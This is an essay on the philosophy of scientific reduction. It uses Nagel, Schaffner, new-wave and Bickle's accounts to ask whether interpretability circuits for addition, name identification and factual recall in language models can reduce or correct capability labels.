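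Philosophers call a property projectible if observing some of its instances can justify conclusions about others. Kim argued that jade is not projectible because it is two different minerals. If the physical states that realize pain differ as much between species, pain is not projectible either. Psychology would then break up into separate sciences of human pain, octopus pain and so on, each with its own laws.

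The same argument is also a problem for benchmarks. Suppose a hundred models do well on a test of IOI, and all of them also keep track of names well in long stories. An evaluator would expect the same of the next model with a high score. But if that model performs IOI with an unrelated circuit, its score may be weak evidence of how well it keeps track of names in stories. On Kim's view, the evaluator would need evidence that the circuits are alike before drawing that conclusion.

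Jerry Fodor replied in 1997 that pain differs from jade, which is nothing more than jadeite or nephrite, because pain is a functional state that new kinds of creature might also have. Whether generalizations about such a state hold across its realizers is an empirical question, which Kim cannot settle by pointing out that the realizers differ. Fodor thought that sciences such as psychology do find reliable laws about physically varied things, though he admitted that he did not know why such laws exist.

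Research on benchmarks gives Fodor some support. Ruan and colleagues predicted scores across 21 families of models without looking at any circuits. But most language models are transformers trained on similar text, so their circuits may be similar enough that Kim would also expect the predictions to work. The trick with long lists also carried over from a sparse model to dense ones, either because the models share a mechanism or because different mechanisms have the same weakness. A better test would compare models that researchers already know have different circuits.

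Whether a finding carries over also depends on the property in question. Both kinds of jade are tough enough for ax heads, which is partly why people valued them, but their densities differ, so measuring jadeite does not reveal the density of nephrite. Similarly, networks that add in different ways agree on ordinary sums but can respond differently to damage. A benchmark result should carry over best to tasks that closely resemble the test, because success on the test requires most of what those tasks require. It is a weaker guide to how the network handles unusual prompts or responds to being changed, which depends more on the circuit.

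### Explaining the filler by its parts

Identifying a capability with its filler does not explain how the filler works. Ronald Endicott (2022) builds on Kim's later work to argue for what he calls part-based functional reduction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that even when the reduced property is identical to the reducing one, researchers can and should also explain its behavior through the properties of its parts. For IOI, this means showing that the circuit produces the right name and explaining how its duplicate-token heads, S-inhibition heads and name movers together do so.

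This may lessen the problem Kim described, because different circuits can share parts. Tigges and colleagues found name movers in Pythia models, and induction heads occur in many language models and contribute to several tasks. Someone who finds a name mover in a new model has some reason to expect it to copy names, even before tracing the rest of the circuit.

But parts can also have different realizers, and the difference may be easy to miss when they share a label. The name mover that Franco and colleagues studied copies the right name whichever name comes first, so findings about how it copies should apply to both orders, but findings about how it locates the name apply to only one.

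## Can a circuit explain a corrected version of a capability claim?

According to Galileo's law, a body falling near the earth's surface accelerates at a constant rate. Newton's theory implies that the acceleration depends on the body's distance from the center of the earth, so it increases slightly as the body falls. One kilometer up, it is about 0.03% lower than at sea level. The difference is tiny, but it makes the two contradict each other, and a consistent theory cannot entail a law that contradicts it. Galileo's law therefore cannot be strictly derived from Newton's theory, even though this is one of Nagel's own textbook cases of reduction.

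When Kantamneni and Tegmark gave GPT-J all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, it got 80.5% right. If "GPT-J adds integers" means that it always gives the right sum, the claim is false, so no true description of its circuit can entail it. Most capability claims about language models have this problem. In 1967, Kenneth Schaffner proposed deriving a corrected version of the reduced theory instead of the original.

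### Schaffner's model and its descendants

Schaffner's model keeps Nagel's bridge laws but changes the conclusion of the argument from T_R to T_R*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists his conditions, which amount to the following:

1. **Connectability:** every basic term of T_R* occurs in T_B, or a bridge law links it to terms that do.
2. **Derivability:** T_R* follows from T_B and the bridge laws. In this sense, T_B explains T_R.
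3. **Correction:** T_R* predicts more accurately than T_R in almost all cases. It also shows why T_R was wrong and why it worked as well as it did.
4. **Strong analogy:** T_R* closely resembles T_R, or its numerical predictions are very close to those of T_R.

In Galileo's case, T_R* is the law that acceleration decreases with the square of the distance from the earth's center. Galileo's version was wrong because it ignored this distance, but it worked because the distance hardly changes during a short fall. Schaffner's main example came from optics. Fresnel's laws give the amplitudes of reflected and refracted light, and Arnold Sommerfeld used Maxwell's equations to derive modified laws that make nearly the same predictions.

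In 2010, Dizadji-Bahmani, Frigg and Hartmann defended a slightly revised version, the generalized Nagel–Schaffner model. In this model, scientists first restrict T_B to the relevant kind of case by adding boundary conditions and auxiliary assumptions. They then use bridge laws to turn the restricted theory into T_R*.

Schaffner later stopped requiring reductions to be complete. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his description of partial reductions as "largely completed reductions containing exceptions or failures of attempted reductions". He had biology in mind, where complete reductions are rare.

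### How language models add

For arithmetic, T_R is the claim that a model answers a + b for all integers a and b. Nikankin and colleagues, who explain arithmetic by a bag of heuristics, looked for the neurons that produce the answers. For each of the four basic operations, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) in the second half of Llama3-8B were enough for the circuit to work. They counted a neuron as a heuristic if its most activating prompts largely matched a simple pattern, such as a result between 150 and 180. They classified 91% of the important neurons as heuristics.

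Disabling all the neurons of one heuristic type lowered accuracy from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on prompts that fit that heuristic's pattern. Accuracy on other prompts fell less. It did not fall further on the matching prompts partly because several heuristics support each answer.

Kantamneni and Tegmark found that GPT-J represents numbers using a line and four circles, with positions on the circles repeating every 2, 5, 10 and 100 steps. The circle with period 10, for example, gives the last digit. The circles may protect against imprecision. When Kantamneni and Tegmark added numbers using only a line that fitted GPT-J's representations almost perfectly, they got fewer than 20% of sums up to 100 right, compared with over 80% for GPT-J.

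They also predicted the activity of GPT-J's most important neurons from the line and circles. Replacing the real activity with these predictions preserved roughly 75% of the performance. However, they could not isolate the step that turns the representations of a and b into a representation of a + b.

On their research site, the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's researchers described in more detail the two paths that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to add 36 and 59. One path combines a number near 36 and a number near 60 into a sum near 92. The other works like a memorized table, in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a sum ending in 5. Together, the two paths give 95.

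A companion paper on the Transformer Circuits Thread explains why the network needs the table. A single feature that adds up its inputs and switches on above some level cannot detect that a sum is 5. If it is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, so the network needs an intermediate step.

The researchers tested the two paths by suppressing parts of them. When they suppressed the features for a final 6, Claude answered 98, which is about the right size and ends in the same digit as 9 + 9. When they suppressed the features for a final 9, it answered 91, although the same reasoning would predict 92. The account is therefore better at predicting which part of the answer will change than at predicting the new digit.

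Claude also uses the table outside arithmetic prompts. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the feature for 6 + 9 helps produce the publication year, 1995, apparently by adding the volume number to 1959. Replacing it with the feature for 9 + 9 changed the year to 1998. Findings like this support keeping the word "adds" in a corrected claim, because the same mechanism produces sums in very different settings.

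The three accounts overlap. The companion paper finds heuristics like those of Nikankin and colleagues, and it treats its paths as high- and low-precision versions of the method with circles. Some features it reports, such as one for sums that begin with 95, do not fit that method.

### Deriving the typical mistake

Of GPT-J's wrong numerical answers, 45.7% were 10 too low and 27.9% were 10 too high. Kantamneni and Tegmark first suspected that GPT-J was failing to carry. If so, answers that are 10 too low should be more common when the last digits add up to 10 or more, but the researchers found no significant difference.

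They then found that the logits tend to rise and fall with a period of 10. A simplified calculation shows why circles would have this effect. Suppose that all four circles count equally, and that a circle with period T adds cos(2πd/T) to the logit of an answer that is off by d. This kind of formula describes modular addition.

| Answer is off by | T = 2 | T = 5 | T = 10 | T = 100 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
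| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.309 | 0.809 | 0.998 | 1.116 |
| 2 | 1 | −0.809 | 0.309 | 0.992 | 1.492 |
| 5 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0.951 | −0.049 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.809 | 3.809 |
| 20 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.309 | 3.309 |

Under the formula, an answer that is off by 10 scores only 0.191 below the right one, while an answer that is off by 1 scores 2.884 below it. A small disturbance can therefore cause an error of 10 but not an error of 1. The formula treats answers that are too high and too low alike, but GPT-J's logits tend to decline as the answers get larger, which favors answers that are too low. Kantamneni and Tegmark think this bias also explains why GPT-J usually makes its mistakes on larger numbers.

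In the real network, the effects of individual neurons on the logits do not follow simple waves. The formula also gives the same logit to answers that are 100 apart, so the network must distinguish them in some other way.

Claude's two paths would lead to the same kind of mistake. If the last digit is right but the estimate is off by more than 5, the answer will be off by 10. For 36 + 59, if the estimate were 88 instead of 92, the nearest number ending in 5 would be 85 instead of 95. Anthropic tested this mechanism by intervening on it, so whether Claude's natural mistakes follow the pattern is an open question.

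### A corrected claim for GPT-J

The findings about GPT-J support this T_R*:

- For whole numbers a and b from 0 to 99, GPT-J usually answers a + b.
- When it answers with another number, this is most often a + b − 10, and next most often a + b + 10.
- Mistakes are more common when a and b are large.

Connectability is easy to satisfy because the bridge laws are conventions, as in modular addition. One such convention is that the token "36" stands for the number 36.

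Derivability holds only in part. As in the generalized model, the circuit law first has to be restricted, in this case to numbers below 100, because GPT-J represents three-digit numbers differently. The restricted law yields the typical mistakes if we assume that disturbances are small. It does not yield the 19.5% error rate that Kantamneni and Tegmark measured, and one step of the mechanism is missing. Schaffner's later notion of a partial reduction fits this case well.

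T_R* also shows why the plain claim worked even though it was wrong. The right answer has the highest logit unless something disturbs it, but answers that differ from it by 10 have logits almost as high.

The demand for better predictions "in almost all cases" is harder to apply. Newton's theory corrects Galileo's prediction by a small amount for almost every fall. GPT-J's answers are whole numbers, so T_R and T_R* predict the same answer for the sums that it gets right, and T_R* can do better only on the rest. If someone knows that GPT-J will answer with a wrong number, guessing a + b − 10 will be right 45.7% of the time, while T_R will always be wrong. But T_R* gives only a rough idea of which sums GPT-J will get wrong.

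### Which sums go wrong

A more specific proposal concerns longer sums. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, gave the language model Qwen3-4B 10,000 problems, each with three ten-digit numbers. The model writes the answer from left to right, so it has to anticipate carries from columns that it has not yet written. Wen and colleagues define the "carry potential" at a digit as

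Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …,

where r₁ is the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, r₂ the sum in the column after that, and so on. The correct carry is Φ rounded down. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens column adds up to 14 and the units column to 11. For the hundreds digit, Φ is therefore 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, and the carry is 1.

Wen and colleagues propose that the model works with a noisy estimate of Φ. The noise follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and the model gets the carry wrong when noise pushes the estimate past a whole number. The table shows what this implies for a correct carry of 1, with σ set to 0.1 for illustration:

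| Carry potential Φ | Chance of a wrong carry |
|---|---|
| 1.01 | 46% |
| 1.1 | 16% |
| 1.3 | 0.1% |
| 1.5 | Below 0.001% |
| 1.9 | 16% |

Wen and colleagues report that Qwen's error rate follows this "bathtub" pattern, high near whole numbers and low in between. The model's last-layer activations also fit the proposal. They form a cluster for each digit, with subgroups for each carry, and the activations for wrong answers tend to lie between clusters.

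With this T_R*, we can identify risky sums in advance, which we cannot do with "Qwen adds integers". It also helps explain why the five-digit addition network gets 445 + 555 wrong. For the thousands digit, Φ = 0.9 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 1, exactly on the boundary. That network ignores the units column, which leaves only 0.99, so it misses the carry.

The derivation is the weak point because Wen and colleagues treat σ as a parameter instead of calculating it from the weights. They suggest that the noise comes partly from attention spread over a long text and from the limited precision of the model's representations. Their T_R* also doesn't apply to GPT-J, where Kantamneni and Tegmark found no sign that failed carries caused the errors. GPT-J produces a short answer as a single token, while Qwen writes digit by digit, so a corrected claim has to specify the model and the kind of sum.

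### Do circuits predict mistakes better than the label?

Nikankin and colleagues examined 50 prompts that Llama3-8B got right and 50 that it got wrong. They hypothesized that the model fails either because too few heuristics apply to a prompt or because the ones that apply raise the right answer's logit too little. The prompts it got wrong had more heuristic neurons on average, which counts against the first explanation. The neurons' total contribution to the right answer was slightly lower for these prompts, which fits the second. A slight difference in averages is not enough to predict which individual sums the model will get wrong.

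Classifiers trained on a model's activations do much better. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) trained them to predict whether Gemma 2 2B would get the first digit of a three-digit sum right. Most types of classifier were over 90% accurate on a balanced set, where guessing would give 50%. Other classifiers could usually recover the correct digit even when the model was about to write a different one.

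The activations therefore contain information about upcoming mistakes. But Sun and colleagues fitted their classifiers to examples of right and wrong answers rather than deriving the predictions from a circuit. The classifiers meet Schaffner's accuracy requirement but do not show why the label fails.

In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested circuits more directly. They ran each circuit with the rest of the model ablated and measured how often it made the same choice as the full model, separately for prompts the model got right and prompts it got wrong. They left out addition because the models made only seven errors on the test set. Their clearest results are for indirect object identification, where GPT-2 small chooses between two names.

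With averages replacing the rest of the model, four circuits matched 97.3% to 99.5% of GPT-2's correct choices but only 11.4% to 41.7% of its errors. The 26-head circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand matched 99.5% of the correct choices and 15.2% of the errors. In most cases where GPT-2 chose the wrong name, this circuit chose the right one.

GPT-2 made 225 errors on one test set of 26,000 prompts, so the claim that it always chooses the right name would be wrong 225 times. The 26-head circuit reproduced only 14.2% of these errors and missed the other 193. If it matches 99.5% of GPT-2's correct choices on this set too, it will also mispredict about 129 of those, for a total of about 322 wrong predictions. In that case, the claim that GPT-2 always chooses the right name would predict its behavior better than the circuit does.

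The rarity of errors does not fully explain why the circuits match more of a model's correct choices than its wrong ones. When Zhang and colleagues looked for a circuit in Gemma-2 using hard science questions, 38.4% of their examples were errors. A circuit with 1% of the connections still matched 80.3% of the correct choices but only 54.4% of the wrong ones. Errors also tend to be close decisions, which small changes can flip. Comparing equally close decisions narrowed several gaps on science questions, but gaps remained for every circuit on the task with names.

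Some circuits do reproduce errors. On a task of completing the documentation of Python functions, one circuit matched 69.4% of the errors and 65.6% of the correct choices. For the task with names, Zhang and colleagues made 63 additions to the 26-head circuit, each an attention head at a particular position. On the 26,000 prompts, the circuit's agreement with GPT-2's errors rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while its agreement on correct choices fell by 0.41 percentage points. Neither biasing the original circuit's output nor adding heads at random achieved this. Much of what causes the errors was therefore in parts of the network that the original circuit left out.

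### How close is close enough?

Sahotra Sarkar objected that "strong analogy" is too vague to define reduction. If nobody has to specify how similar T_R* must be to T_R, almost any revision could count as a correction. For the five-digit addition network, even "combines neighboring columns" could pass as a close analogue of "adds".

Schaffner's other conditions require T_R* to follow from T_B and predict better than T_R, which rules out many revisions. But they don't limit how far T_R* may depart from T_R. If a network always answers 7, for example, a true description of that behavior would satisfy these conditions as a "correction" of the claim that the network adds.

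Thomas Nickles suggested in 1973 that mathematical limits can sometimes make the analogy precise. In special relativity, the momentum of a body with mass m and velocity v is mv/√(1 − v²/c²), where c is the speed of light. As v/c approaches 0, this momentum approaches Newton's mv. At 1% of the speed of light, the two formulas differ by 0.005%.

The noisy carry model has a similar limit. As σ approaches 0, the chance of a wrong carry approaches 0 for any sum whose carry potential is not a whole number. If Φ is exactly 1, as in 445 + 555, half of all disturbances, however small, push the estimate below the boundary. Taken literally, the model approaches perfect addition everywhere except on these sums. Nickles also required that the limit make physical sense, which here would mean showing that better models behave as if they had less noise.

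Other philosophers define a distance between theories or their models, but someone still has to choose which measure of distance to use. For example, an answer of 85 instead of 95 is only about 10% too low, which may be fine for a rough estimate but is wrong on a school test.

For capability claims, the simplest measure of the analogy between T_R and T_R* is the share of prompts on which they predict the same answer. If T_R* describes the model perfectly, this share equals the model's accuracy. With a threshold of 95%, the claim "adds numbers below 100" would be close enough to its corrected version for Llama3.1-8B, which gets 98.0% of the sums right, but not for GPT-J (80.5%) or Pythia-6.9B (77.2%).

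A second set of thresholds would test whether the circuit supports the correction. The table applies some possible ones to the circuits for choosing between names, again assuming that the original circuit matches 99.5% of correct choices:

| Requirement | Original circuit | Extended circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Matches at least 99% of correct choices | 99.5%: pass | About 99.1%: pass |
| Matches at least 70% of errors | 14.2%: fail | 75.1%: pass |
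| Mispredicts fewer than 225 of 26,000 prompts, the plain label's total | About 320: fail | About 290: fail |

The extended circuit predicts many more of GPT-2's mistakes than the label does, but it also predicts mistakes that GPT-2 doesn't make. Which of the two predicts better depends on whether one cares more about overall accuracy or about the errors.

Researchers also have to specify the test prompts for any such threshold. The five-digit addition network would pass a 95% threshold on random sums but fail it on sums where every carry has to pass through two columns whose digits add up to 9. The cutoff would still be a convention, but if researchers fixed it and the prompts before looking at the circuit, they could no longer revise a claim until it fit and then call the result close enough.

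## When does a circuit-level account replace a capability label?

Schaffner's model applies when the corrected claim stays close to the original. But a circuit sometimes shows that a network does something only loosely like what its label describes, and evaluators then have to decide whether to keep, revise or drop the label. The new wave reductionists, mainly Clifford Hooker, Paul and Patricia Churchland and John Bickle, placed all three outcomes on one scale. Factual recall is a good test of their account because "the model knows that A is B" leads people to expect the model to do several things, and language models have not always done all of them.

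### An image of the old theory

Hooker presented the account in 1981, in *Towards a General Theory of Reduction*. His schema, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, has two parts:

1. T_B and C_R together entail T_R*.
2. T_R* stands in an "analog relation" to T_R.

The conditions C_R restrict T_B to the cases T_R covers. The analog relation is a likeness between the two theories, and a strong enough likeness justifies the claim that T_R reduces to T_B.

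The new-wave model resembles Schaffner's but adds a rule about vocabulary. Schaffner allows T_R* to use the terms of the old theory, so its derivation may need bridge laws. Hooker and the Churchlands require T_R* to be stated entirely in the vocabulary of T_B, so the derivation stays within T_B and needs no bridge laws. Paul Churchland calls this version of T_R* an image of the old theory.

The gas law shows the difference. Nagel's derivation first reaches pV = (2/3)N⟨E⟩, then uses a bridge law to introduce temperature. On the new wave account, the deduction stops at that equation, which is already the image. Physicists then compare it with pV = NkT and see that the two have the same form, with (2/3)⟨E⟩ in place of kT.

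In *Reduction, Qualia, and the Direct Introspection of Brain States* (1985), Churchland treats such a match as only a guide to which term to swap for which, not as a claim that both name the same thing. A true theory can therefore contain an image of a false one. Churchland's example is the caloric theory of heat, which has a "moderately impressive" image in statistical mechanics although caloric does not exist. Scientists decide whether the terms name the same thing only after assessing the match. If most of the old principles have close counterparts, and the conditions in C_R are not wildly false, they may conclude that temperature is mean kinetic energy.

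### The scale from retention to replacement

Churchland and Churchland, in *Intertheoretic Reduction*, and Bickle (2012), in *Structuralist Contributions*, give examples from along the scale:

| Old theory | New theory | What happened to the old entities and properties |
|---|---|---|
| Optics | Electromagnetism | Kept: visible light is electromagnetic radiation |
| Kepler's laws | Newton's mechanics | Kept with a correction: planets' orbits are not quite ellipses |
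| Newton's mechanics | Special relativity | Revised: a body has a mass only relative to a frame of reference |
| Phlogiston chemistry | Oxygen chemistry | Dropped: there is no phlogiston |

Relativity preserves Newton's predictions for slow-moving bodies but not his concept of mass. Newton treated mass as a property of the body alone, while relativity treats it as a relation between the body and a frame of reference.

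Philosophers can disagree about where a case belongs. The Churchlands use temperature as an example of a smooth reduction, but Bickle places it closer to the middle because the match is exact only in a mathematical limit that no finite collection of molecules reaches.

A poor match can also result from a flaw in the new theory. Nineteenth-century physicists tried to explain the energy of stars by chemistry and mechanics, which could have kept a star shining for only a few tens of millions of years. Geologists already had evidence that the Earth was much older. Astronomers were right to keep their observations, which physicists later explained by nuclear fusion. So if a circuit has no counterpart for a feature people expect of a capability, researchers should check whether the model really lacks that feature before concluding that the label is wrong.

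### What "the model knows that A is B" leads people to expect

Suppose someone says that a model knows that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space. Most people would then expect at least three things:

- **Stable answers:** the model gives the same answer however one words the question.
- **The reverse answer:** the model can answer both "Who was Valentina Tereshkova?" and "Who was the first woman in space?"
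- **Use in inference:** the model can combine the fact with others, for example to work out which country the first woman in space came from.

These expectations form a small theory of the kind Churchland finds in everyday psychology, and they serve as T_R here. A fair test of the second expectation uses only relations that have a definite inverse, such as parent and child. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping the two halves of a sentence does not always give a valid inverse. For example, dogs are mammals, but not all mammals are dogs.

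### Tests of the reverse answer

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts, each in 30 wordings, and then tested it with new wordings. One group of facts always put the description before the name, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". For these facts, GPT-3 gave the right name 96.7% of the time when the question contained the description, but gave the right description 0.1% of the time when the question contained the name. A second group put the name first. For these, GPT-3 gave the right description 50.0% of the time when given the name, and the right name 0% of the time when given the description. In the latter case, it assigned the correct name no higher a probability than a random one.

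The results for questions in the original order support the first expectation, at least when the answer is a name, but the results for reversed questions contradict the second. Yet the models could make the inference, since GPT-4 had no trouble reversing a fact that appeared in its prompt.

Berglund and colleagues also asked GPT-4 about the parents of 1,000 celebrities. It named the parent 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. Asked about the same pairs in reverse, it named the child only 33% of the time. For example, it named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name Pfeiffer's son. This result is weaker evidence than the fine-tuning experiment, because nobody outside OpenAI knew which orders had appeared in GPT-4's training text.

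In another experiment relevant to whether models can use what they have learned, Llama-1 models learned instructions for answering certain questions. The models followed the instructions over 80% of the time when the instructions gave the question before the answer, but less than 7% of the time, probably by chance, when the answer came first.

These are old models, and researchers have since found ways to reduce the problem. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on text in both its original and reversed word order, keeping names intact. The resulting models did far better on reversal tasks than standard models trained with the same compute. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, changed only the fine-tuning data and raised a one-billion-parameter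 model's success rate from near zero to 50%. A model that writes out its reasoning might also get around the problem by listing candidates and checking each one in the direction it has learned.

A model that gets better at answering reversed questions may not have stored the fact in a form that works both ways. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) examines models that learn by filling in hidden words. On reversed questions about invented celebrities, BERT-Large scored 86.4% and a version of Gemma-3 4B scored 45.0%. Both scores fell to 0% when the training never hid the first-named item, so the models never had to predict it from the rest of the fact.

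Coda-Forno and colleagues then compared the activations for a fact with those for its reverse and found them far apart. If the models had learned a general operation for reversing facts, the difference between a fact and its reverse should have had a recognizable pattern. A linear classifier could not distinguish this difference from the difference between two unrelated facts in Gemma, or between two facts about the same subject in BERT. The models seem to have learned each direction as a separate entry, although the entries could still be linked in a nonlinear way that the classifier could not detect.

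### How networks recall a fact

*Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) summarizes the three stages of factual recall that Geva and colleagues proposed in 2023. For the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", early attention heads first gather the parts of the name at its last token. MLPs then add what the model has learned about Merkel to that position. Finally, information about the question reaches the end of the prompt, and attention heads there extract the matching attribute, "German".

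The last stage is less selective than this suggests. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, studied it mainly in Pythia-2.8B, with prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of". They found four mechanisms whose effects on the logits add up:

- **Subject heads** attend to "Colosseum" and raise the logits of things associated with it, such as Italy and Rome.
- **Relation heads** attend to "country of" and raise the logits of many countries, whatever the subject is.
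- **Mixed heads** do both.
- **MLPs** also raise the logits of many answers of the right type.

A simplified calculation with made-up numbers shows why the sum works better than its parts:

| Candidate | From the subject | From the relation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Rome | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Spain | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Italy scores the same as Rome on the subject alone and the same as Spain on the relation alone. Only Italy scores high on both. If the prompt ends in "city of" instead, the second column gives cities higher scores, and Rome scores highest overall.

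This mechanism also explains some behavior we would not expect from the label "knows." Subject heads promote the same attributes whatever the prompt, so one still promotes "basketball" when the question is which country Michael Jordan is from. Chughtai and colleagues did find irrelevant facts about the subject among the model's most likely answers. They counted the model as correct on a prompt if the right answer was among its top ten tokens, though it usually came first.

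Hochman and colleagues studied the second stage more closely in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. To test which layers have to process the name, they made its representation skip some layers and fed those layers activations from a prompt about someone else. In their illustration, the model still answers "German" when the representation of "Angela Merkel" skips straight to layer 4 and then to layer 8. When it skips straight to layer 5, the model answers "English", which is correct for Bill Gates, the person in the other prompt.

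For most facts, the model needed more than one layer, and often these layers were not adjacent, so no single place in the network holds the fact. Most facts also had at least one alternative set of layers that could also work, usually a longer and deeper one that the model does not normally rely on.

### Building the image

These findings supply an image of "the model knows that A is B" in terms of components and logits:

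If the prompt activates the representation of A and its wording activates the components for relation r, B receives contributions from both and gets the highest logit.

The image entails most of the first expectation, namely that answers are stable across wordings that activate the right components. It does not entail the reverse answer. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) describes an idealized case in which weights lead from a "Michael Jordan" feature to features for facts about Jordan. Those weights have an effect only when the Jordan feature is active. A prompt that describes Jordan without naming him does not activate that feature, so the same weights cannot supply his name. The model needs other weights for that, which training has to produce separately.

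| Expectation | Behavior of the models tested | Counterpart in the image |
|---|---|---|
| Stable answers | Good for names, weaker for descriptions | Yes, if the wording activates the right components |
| The reverse answer | Near zero without special training | None, unless the model has learned a second association |
| Use in inference | Easier with facts in the prompt than with facts from training | Partial: B becomes available, but nothing ensures that a later step uses it |

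The circuit account does not supply the reverse answer, and the models fail that test too, so the omission is not just a gap in the account. It would still be premature to give up the expectation about inference, because models may have mechanisms for combining facts that an account of single-fact recall leaves out.

Factual recall therefore belongs near the middle of the scale, and it resembles the case of mass. In Newton's mechanics, we describe a body's mass without specifying a frame of reference, and with the everyday label, we describe a model as knowing a fact without specifying a cue. In the image, mass is relative to a frame and knowledge of a fact is relative to a cue. The model can recall B given A, and it may or may not also be able to recall A given B. The label still works when people ask in the learned direction, just as Newton's laws still work at low speeds.

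A model specially trained to answer in both directions is closer to the retentive end. Its image contains two associations, which together entail both answers. Someone who thinks that knowing a fact means having one piece of information used to answer both questions would still have to revise the label.

### Endicott's dilemma

Endicott (1998), in *Collapse of the New Wave*, argues that the scale adds nothing to the older models. At the retentive end, the new wave accepts that properties of the two theories are identical. If temperature is mean kinetic energy, a gas has a certain temperature if and only if it has the corresponding energy, which is one of Nagel's bridge laws. Every objection to bridge laws, including multiple realization, therefore applies to the new wave too. At the other end, scientists discard the old theory, which Endicott calls replacement rather than reduction.

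Bickle replied that only the construction and deduction of the image, T_R*, belong to the reduction, and that conclusions about what exists come afterwards. Endicott answered that unless T_R* is compared with T_R, deducing it would have no bearing on T_R. In *Post-Structuralist Angst* (2001), he added that giving up the identities would leave only a match of form, which is open to Moulines's objection.

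Endicott seems right that a smooth reduction implies bridge laws. New-wave reductionists can still claim a difference in method, because Churchland holds that smooth reductions justify identities, not the other way around. This method is useful for work on circuits because researchers can trace how Pythia completes a sentence about the Colosseum without first guessing what knowing a fact is identical to.

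The dilemma is also weaker for cases in the middle. Endicott says that such cases divide into parts that scientists keep and parts that they replace. This partly describes factual recall, which still includes the forward answer but no longer automatically includes the reverse one. It fits mass less well, since physicists still talk about mass but did not keep Newton's property.

A separate objection concerns the rule about vocabulary. Endicott doubts that anyone can build an image from the lower level alone, because theories at different levels influence each other as they develop. Molecular biologists arrived at the term "cistron" because Mendel's theory led them to look for something that functions as a gene. The circuit account of recall has a similar history. Chughtai and colleagues started from a list of subjects, relations and correct attributes, and defined subject heads and relation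 heads by the part of the prompt that produces their effect on the correct answer. Without the idea of a fact, they would have had no reason to sort the heads this way. The image above breaks the rule if the rule forbids such borrowing, but if the rule allows it, Hooker's model differs little from Schaffner's.

### Judging likeness without settling what the label means

Bickle admits that neither Schaffner nor Hooker made "analogy" precise. In a 1998 book, Bickle tried to measure it by treating theories as collections of mathematical structures, as the structuralists do. If the old theory and its image do not quite match, Bickle "blurs" the collections by adding nearby structures until they do. The less blurring a reduction requires, the smoother it is. Bickle worked this out for the small corrections that forces between molecules make to the gas laws.

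For factual recall, as with addition, one can instead count how often the plain claim predicts the model's answer. GPT-4 had named the parent in all 1,573 pairs and the child in 33% of them. If half the questions ask for the child, "GPT-4 knows these facts" is right about 66.5% of the time. If only one question in 100 does, it is right about 99.3% of the time. The circuits are the same in both cases, so someone has to decide how much naming the child matters to knowing the fact.

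Churchland's definition of reduction allows for this decision. It requires counterparts for the "central principles" of the old theory, which he explains as those of "semantic and systematic importance". Semantic importance depends on what the old terms mean. This dependence on meaning also helps explain why caloric disappeared even though the new theory contains a good image of much of caloric theory. Being a fluid was central to the idea of caloric but not to the idea of heat.

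It is unclear whether being able to give the reverse answer is central to knowing a fact in this way. Berglund and colleagues leave open whether people also have some form of the reversal curse. If people do, ordinary speakers may already say that someone knows a fact without expecting them to recall it in both directions, and the circuit would require less revision of the label than it seemed to.

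As with the thresholds for addition, evaluators should decide in advance how much each expectation counts, and the right choice may depend on what the tool is for. Reversal is necessary for a tool that identifies people from descriptions but not for one that answers questions about named people. A circuit could then justify dropping "knows" for the first tool and keeping it for the second.

Evaluators who dropped the label would replace it with another claim about behavior, not with a description of attention heads. Endicott cites the view of William Wimsatt and Robert McCauley that theories replace each other only when they compete to explain the same things at the same level, as phlogiston and oxygen did. The competitor to "GPT-4 knows who these celebrities' parents are" is the claim that GPT-4 can usually name the parent when given the child, but can name the child only a third of the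 time when given the parent. The circuit explains why evaluators should test the two directions separately.

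## Does changing a circuit and measuring behavior amount to a reduction?

The accounts of reduction considered so far start from a statement about the higher level, such as a law, a corrected claim or a causal role. John Bickle argued that laboratory neuroscientists reduce the mind without any such statement. They change something in an animal's cells and measure how its behavior changes. Interpretability researchers do much the same when they disable part of a network and rerun a benchmark. If Bickle is right, these researchers may already have reduced some capabilities.

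### Intervene and track

Bickle set out this "ruthless reductionism" in a 2003 book and a 2006 paper. It has three steps:

1. Intervene on cells or molecules in a living animal.
2. Track the animal's behavior with tests that psychologists accept as measures of a mental function, such as memory.
3. If the behavior changes as expected, conclude that the molecules explain the function.

Bickle calls this model "intervene and track" and denies that it is a relation between theories. It therefore needs no bridge laws, and it doesn't matter whether psychology has any laws to derive.

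The main example is CREB, a protein that helps switch genes on and off. Animals have to make new proteins to turn a short-term memory into a lasting one, and CREB helps start that process. In 1994, Roussoudan Bourtchouladze and colleagues tested mice that lacked two forms of CREB. The mice did as well as their normal littermates on memory tests given soon after learning, but worse on long-term versions of the same tests.

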